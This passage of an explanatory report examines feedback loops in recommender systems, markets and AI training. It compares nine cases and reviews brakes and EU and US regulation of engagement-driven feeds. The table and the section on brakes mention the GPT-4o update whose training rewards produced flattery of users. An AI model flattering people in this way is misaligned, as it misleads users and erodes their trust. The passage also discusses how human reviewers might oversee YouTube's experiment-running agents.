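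Another approach is to adjust the training data. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, estimates how likely each record is to have come from each version and weights the records accordingly during training. In his simulations, this gave less biased and more precise results than other methods. Brennan and colleagues point out that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

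An experiment can also separate the effect of training on exploration data from the effect of showing people exploratory videos. *PIE* (2023) describes a test on Facebook Watch, a video service, with four groups of users. The groups differed in whether people saw exploratory videos and in whether the model that served them had trained on data from such videos. The researchers removed some ordinary data from one model's training set so that both sets were the same size. Comparing two groups that see the same kinds of video but have different models can then measure the effect of the exploration data.

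### Splitting users and videos together

Training on separate data doesn't remove the problem of shared creators. Researchers can measure part of the creators' response by splitting the videos as well as the users. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this on a short-video platform with billions of users. Each group of users received recommendations only from its own random set of videos, and the researchers often kept all of a creator's videos in the same set.

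The share of users who explore has to match the share of videos they explore. If 5% of users explored all the platform's videos, they would spread their attention so thinly that few videos would gain much. Limiting them to 5% of the videos gives each of those videos about as much exploration as it would get after a full launch.

Su and colleagues compared the existing system with one that reserved places for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos received over 10,000 positive reactions under the new system, and the increase was about the same for videos that received over 10 million. These counts exclude reactions a video received while it was still getting extra promotion.

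The gap in early successes widened during the experiment, and Su and colleagues found that creators in the new system's group were making more videos that caught on. This is good evidence of a feedback loop through creators that an ordinary A/B test would have missed, although the paper gives no figures for the creators' response.

In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether a larger stock of successful videos makes viewers happier by hiding a random part of the stock from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the harm grew over time, so a test of a few days would have understated it. The researchers infer that adding successful videos would increase satisfaction. This is plausible, but removing videos at random is not the exact opposite of promoting new ones. The count of satisfied users also relies on a model's predictions of survey answers.

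Other researchers have used the same kind of split to measure how many videos find an audience. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) explains that an ordinary test can't measure this because both groups of users draw on the same pool of videos. *Online Matching* (2023) divided the pool into ten slices and gave each experiment one slice and 6% of user traffic.

*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) used both designs. An ordinary A/B test showed that a filter cut exploratory showings by 20% and made viewers more satisfied with the items they saw. A joint split of users and items then showed that the filter also increased the number of items the system could recommend.

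The joint split has its own biases, because each version has fewer users to learn from and fewer videos to choose from, which may hurt one version more than the other. Brennan and colleagues compared several designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, ordinary A/B tests overstated how often people accepted recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. Splitting users and items together reduced the error most in the main comparison, ahead of using separate data or assigning clusters of similar users to the same version. But the best design varied with the algorithms. The simulated supply of items also followed a fixed schedule, so the results don't show how well any design captures creators' responses.

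Real creators can also copy videos from the other group. If arguments about chain oil become popular in one group's videos, a hobbyist in the other group may hear about them and start one too. A longer experiment gives creators more time to respond to the new system, but also more time to copy the other group.

Assigning each country to a single version would reduce this copying where creators mostly serve viewers in their own country. But the results would be less precise, because there are few countries and they differ in many ways.

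### Hidden feedback loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world.

For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Better product choices change which reviews people click, and the second system may learn from those clicks. Systems that belong to different companies can also affect each other, as when investment firms' models trade the same shares.

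Google has used its agents on two YouTube surfaces with separate models, which could create a hidden feedback loop between them. If the agents on one surface started to favour longer videos, viewers would arrive at the other with more long videos in their histories, and the agents there would find that long videos do well. An A/B test on either surface would miss this because both test groups would receive the same version of the other surface.

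Google could test for such an interaction by independently assigning users to the old or new version of each surface, creating four groups. If the combined effect of the two changes differed from the sum of their separate effects, the systems would be influencing each other. No published evidence shows that they have influenced each other.

Sculley and colleagues argue that all feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as may happen when a company updates its models infrequently. This is a reason to doubt that faster loops are always harder to detect. They draw on engineering experience, though, and don't measure how long any loop went unnoticed.

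Google's paper provides good evidence that agents can design and test changes faster than engineers, but it is only an inference that people notice less as a result. The agents explain each proposal and the journal keeps the results, which may be a better record than engineers leave. At Kuaishou, automation found more problems than people did. In a sample of 500 cases, the agent flagged 142 as bad, and reviewers confirmed 95% of them. People working by hand had found only 36. But these were faults visible in the recommendations, such as repeated products, which are easier to spot than a gradual change in what sellers offer.

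At 15 minutes per experiment, checking 100 experiments in the journal each week would also take 25 hours, and Google built the system partly to save engineers that kind of work. The company could test its oversight by adding invented experiments with known faults to copies of the journal, then counting how many faults reviewers find at ten experiments a week and at 100.

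## The nine cases compared by speed, strength, visibility and brakes

YouTube's agents can take a change from idea to live test within days, while an error in a Zestimate may take months to affect another home's sale price. The table compares all nine cases. Robinhood and Silicon Valley Bank have separate rows because a list of stocks and a bank run involve different loops. "Unknown" means the published evidence doesn't show whether the live loop enlarged disturbances or let them fade.

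| Case | Automated stages | Cycle time | Loop gain | Outcome | Who noticed first | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's estimate | Valuation | Weeks to months | Below one (estimate) | Faded | Outside researchers | Buyers' own judgement; averaging across homes |
| Engagement ranking on Facebook and X | Ranking | Probably months for publishers | 0.07 to 0.4 for number of posts (rough); not measured for tone | Unknown | Publishers and political parties | Smaller rewards for anger and resharing |
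| Fast video feeds | Ranking, logging, retraining | About 13 minutes at Kuaishou | Not measured | Unknown; unstable in a simulation | Researchers | Lower scores for some videos in a Facebook test |
| AI-made videos and songs | Production, ranking, some listening | Not measured | Not measured | Uploads amplified | A music distributor, in Smith's case | Limited audience; removed songs; halted payments |
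| GPT-4o update | Scoring, training | About ten weeks between updates | Not measured | Unknown; stopped in the first round | Testers, then users | Withdrawal |
| AI-written web pages | Writing, search, answers | Days through search; longer through training | Not measured | Unknown; variety lost in simulations | Researchers | Original human text, in experiments |
| Robinhood's list | Choice of stocks shown | Minutes to a day | About 0.15 from day to day (rough) | Faded | Short sellers | Short selling; a list that restarts daily |
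| Silicon Valley Bank | Few | Minutes to hours | Apparently above one | Unstable | Large depositors | Closure by the regulator |
| Flash crash | Much of the trading | Under a second to a minute | Not measured | Unstable for minutes, then recovered | The exchange's software | A five-second halt |
| YouTube's agents | Design, training, testing | Days to weeks | Not measured | Unknown | No fault reported | Nothing reported |

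### Speed, gain and correction delay

Both of the loops that became unstable were fast, but they were also financial, and people in them had a reason to get out before others did. The loop involving Robinhood's list could also complete a cycle within a day, but its effects faded. The video feeds would be the best test of speed outside finance, but their outcome is unknown.

Zillow and the flash crash show why speed alone is a poor guide. Faster trading would make the Zillow loop recover sooner. In the pessimistic version of the calculation, about 80% of an error survives each trip around the loop, so at ten weeks a trip, the error takes about two years to shrink to a tenth of its size. If homes sold within a week and people responded in the same way, it would take less than three months.

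The E-mini market was already fast before 6 May 2010, and the same high-frequency traders had been active on the previous three days without a crash, so speed doesn't explain why that afternoon was different. On 6 May, almost all the waiting buy orders disappeared. Each sale could therefore move the price much further than usual, which probably pushed the loop gain above one. Because the market was fast, the damage took minutes instead of days.

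The cases also differ in how many times each loop could run before a correction. OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o three days after the rollout started, less than a twentieth of the usual interval between updates. In the flash crash, 13 minutes passed between the start of the fund's sale and the halt. The selling program reacted to the previous minute's trading, so its loop could run about 13 times in that period. The loop through stop orders could run many more times in the last few seconds.

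Facebook took more than two years to correct its loop. If publishers adjusted their style every three months, they had time for about ten rounds. Nobody knows whether the change in their posts grew over those rounds, because nobody measured the gain. The disturbances in Zillow's loop appear to have faded even though nobody corrected it.

Gain and delay therefore fit the known outcomes better than speed does. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates of gain are rough and cover only a few cases, mostly in finance and housing, where outsiders could collect prices.

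### Who could observe the loops

Automation does not necessarily make loops harder to see. The flash crash involved automated trading, but it is one of the best documented cases because the exchange's records show which account made each trade. Those records were confidential, however, and people who have studied them still disagree about the cause.

Zillow's valuation software is private, but its estimates are public. Until August 2020, Robinhood also published how many of its users held each stock. Outsiders could therefore study Zillow's loop and trade against Robinhood's.

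Feeds leave records that are at least as detailed, but the platform keeps them private. Outsiders can count a post's likes but don't know who saw it, where it appeared or which version of the model put it there. For Facebook's 2018 change and the GPT-4o update, they have had to rely largely on leaks and the companies' own accounts. Access to records seems to explain the difference in visibility between these cases better than the number of automated stages does.

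How visible a loop is also depends on the kind of harm it does. A share price of one cent is obviously wrong, and a bank can count its withdrawals, but a feed whose posts get slightly angrier every month shows no obvious sign of harm, even to someone with all the logs.

### What the selection of cases hides

These cases are here because someone studied them or something went wrong, so they can't show how common unstable loops are. For every ranking model in the table, many others retrain without researchers studying them, and some of those may have faults that nobody has found.

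The selection can also make fast loops look less stable than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 fast loops and 1,000 slow ones, and ten of each become unstable. People notice nine of the fast failures because they are sudden, but only one of the slow failures because the others look like ordinary changes in taste. A list of known failures would contain nine fast loops and one slow loop, even though both kinds failed at the same rate.

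A fairer study would use loops chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. A large company could list every model that retrains on data it influences, introduce a small, harmless disturbance into each, and record whether the disturbance grew or faded. The company would have to publish the uneventful results along with the failures.

### Brakes on gain and brakes on delay

A brake can reduce how much of a disturbance each cycle of the loop passes on to the next, or the number of cycles before a correction. The table classifies each brake by its main effect.

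| Brake | Acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large predictions during training | Gain | Makes predictions less accurate |
| Exploration | Gain, and partly delay | Shows people some poor recommendations |
| Retained original data | Gain | Also preserves any errors in that data |
| Royalties limited to each subscriber's own fee | Gain | Doesn't affect content with real viewers |
| Withdrawal of a model | Delay | Someone has to notice the fault |
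| Trading halt | Delay | People may resume selling afterwards |

Exploration affects both because random recommendations make the training data depend less on the model's earlier choices and reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

Brakes on gain work even if nobody has noticed a problem, which makes them attractive for slow changes that are hard to notice. Limiting royalties to each subscriber's own fee, for example, would have made Michael Smith's bots unprofitable from the start. But a company has to know roughly how its loop works to choose the right brake, since a penalty on large predictions would have had no effect on Smith's bots.

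Withdrawing a model removes the harm but doesn't change the loop's gain. If OpenAI had restored the old GPT-4o and then trained the next update with the same rewards, the flattery could have returned. A trading halt pauses the loop, which helps only if something changes in the meantime. Buyers came back during the E-mini's pause, but in China in January 2016 the selling continued after the first halt.

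Robinhood's price jumps faded partly because short sellers could profit from them. Viewers of a video feed have no similar way to bet against an overrated video. They can skip it, but the platform decides how much weight to give a skip.

### EU duties to find and reduce the effects

Legal duties could shorten the correction delay by making companies look for harmful loops before users complain. The most extensive duties are in the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These companies must assess how their design and algorithms could harm elections, public health, minors or people's wellbeing, and then reduce those risks (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer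 a feed that isn't based on profiling. In August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT to the list of services they cover, classifying it as a search engine.

The European Commission made three preliminary findings in 2026 that directly concern engagement loops. In the first, on 6 February, it objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools.

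In its second finding, on 10 July, the Commission made similar objections to Instagram and Facebook. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, it wants Meta to turn off automatic playback and endless scrolling by default and make its recommendations less focused on engagement.

The third, on 6 November, was about the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how interacting with one type of video leads the feed to recommend more like it. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports the Commission's finding that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm gives watch time priority over that request. The Commission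 therefore wants TikTok to give more weight to stated preferences and stop using watch time as a criterion.

Meeting this last demand would affect the loop's gain, because an extra minute of watching would no longer directly move similar videos up the feed. But the loop could continue through likes and comments, the kind of signals that publishers said rewarded outrage after Facebook's 2018 change. The result would depend on which signals replaced watch time.

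TikTok rejects the November finding and told Reuters that the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Some lawyers also have doubts about the Meta finding. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

All three findings were still preliminary in early December 2026. By then the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the law but fined only X, Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

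The Meta finding came almost 26 months after the Commission opened the case in May 2024. A feed with Kuaishou's cycle time would complete about 86,000 cycles in that period. An investigation this slow can't stop a fast runaway loop, but it is better suited to permanent design features, such as which signals the ranking model may use.

### A proposed off switch and American state laws

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would let people turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and how much protection it would provide. The proposal can't take effect until the member states and the European Parliament have considered it.

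Several members of the Parliament object that an off switch leaves the work to users. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats want non-personalised recommendations by default, and addictive features only for people who ask for them. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues lends the objection some support, because most participants had not chosen the chronological feed and switching the algorithm off did not undo its apparent effect. An off switch may therefore change less than a different default would. The Kids Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, would set rules for minors.

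In the United States, the main restrictions on feeds for minors are state laws. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving users they know to be minors a feed based on their personal data without a parent's consent, with some exceptions. A federal appeals court declined to block most of the law in September 2025. As passed, it requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027, so December 2026 is too early to judge its full effect. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a similar restriction that begins only after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

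### Evidence that legal duties have an effect

The EU's law has produced many documents but little evidence that feeds have changed. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment describes software that spreads out similar videos when repeated viewing could be harmful. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. TikTok justifies its lower risk rating partly by the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. But the software deals with videos that follow the rules, so those removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video about the same eating disorder. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether they work.

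Many auditors of the 2026 reports declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because the regulators had information the auditors could not see. KPMG, for example, did not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Deloitte excluded seven risks at the shopping site Shein, including some related to how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them. An investigation can therefore delay public evidence about the systems that worry regulators most.

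Comparing assessments from one year to the next has also become harder. Scott and Jahangir found that Meta had merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments and cut their total length by 45%. They also found that TikTok, Bing and others had changed how they score risk, so a lower score could now come from either a safer feed or a new scoring method.

Giving researchers access to platform data could fill some of these gaps, but companies and regulators disagree about whether platforms provide enough. ČT24 reports that in October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding about researchers' access to TikTok's public data. To measure a feedback loop, researchers would need more than public data, including records of what the feed offered each person and when the company changed the model.

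A platform could provide direct evidence with an experiment on adults. It would stop using watch time to rank recommendations for randomly chosen users and keep the normal ranking for a control group. After a user watched one video with a sensitive theme, the platform would count how many of the next 1,000 recommendations repeated that theme. Facebook's earlier test with borderline videos suggests that such a change need not reduce engagement. Like other experiments on a small share of users, this one would miss any response by creators. Comparing California with states without a similar law would have the same limitation, because most creators in these states have viewers in both places.
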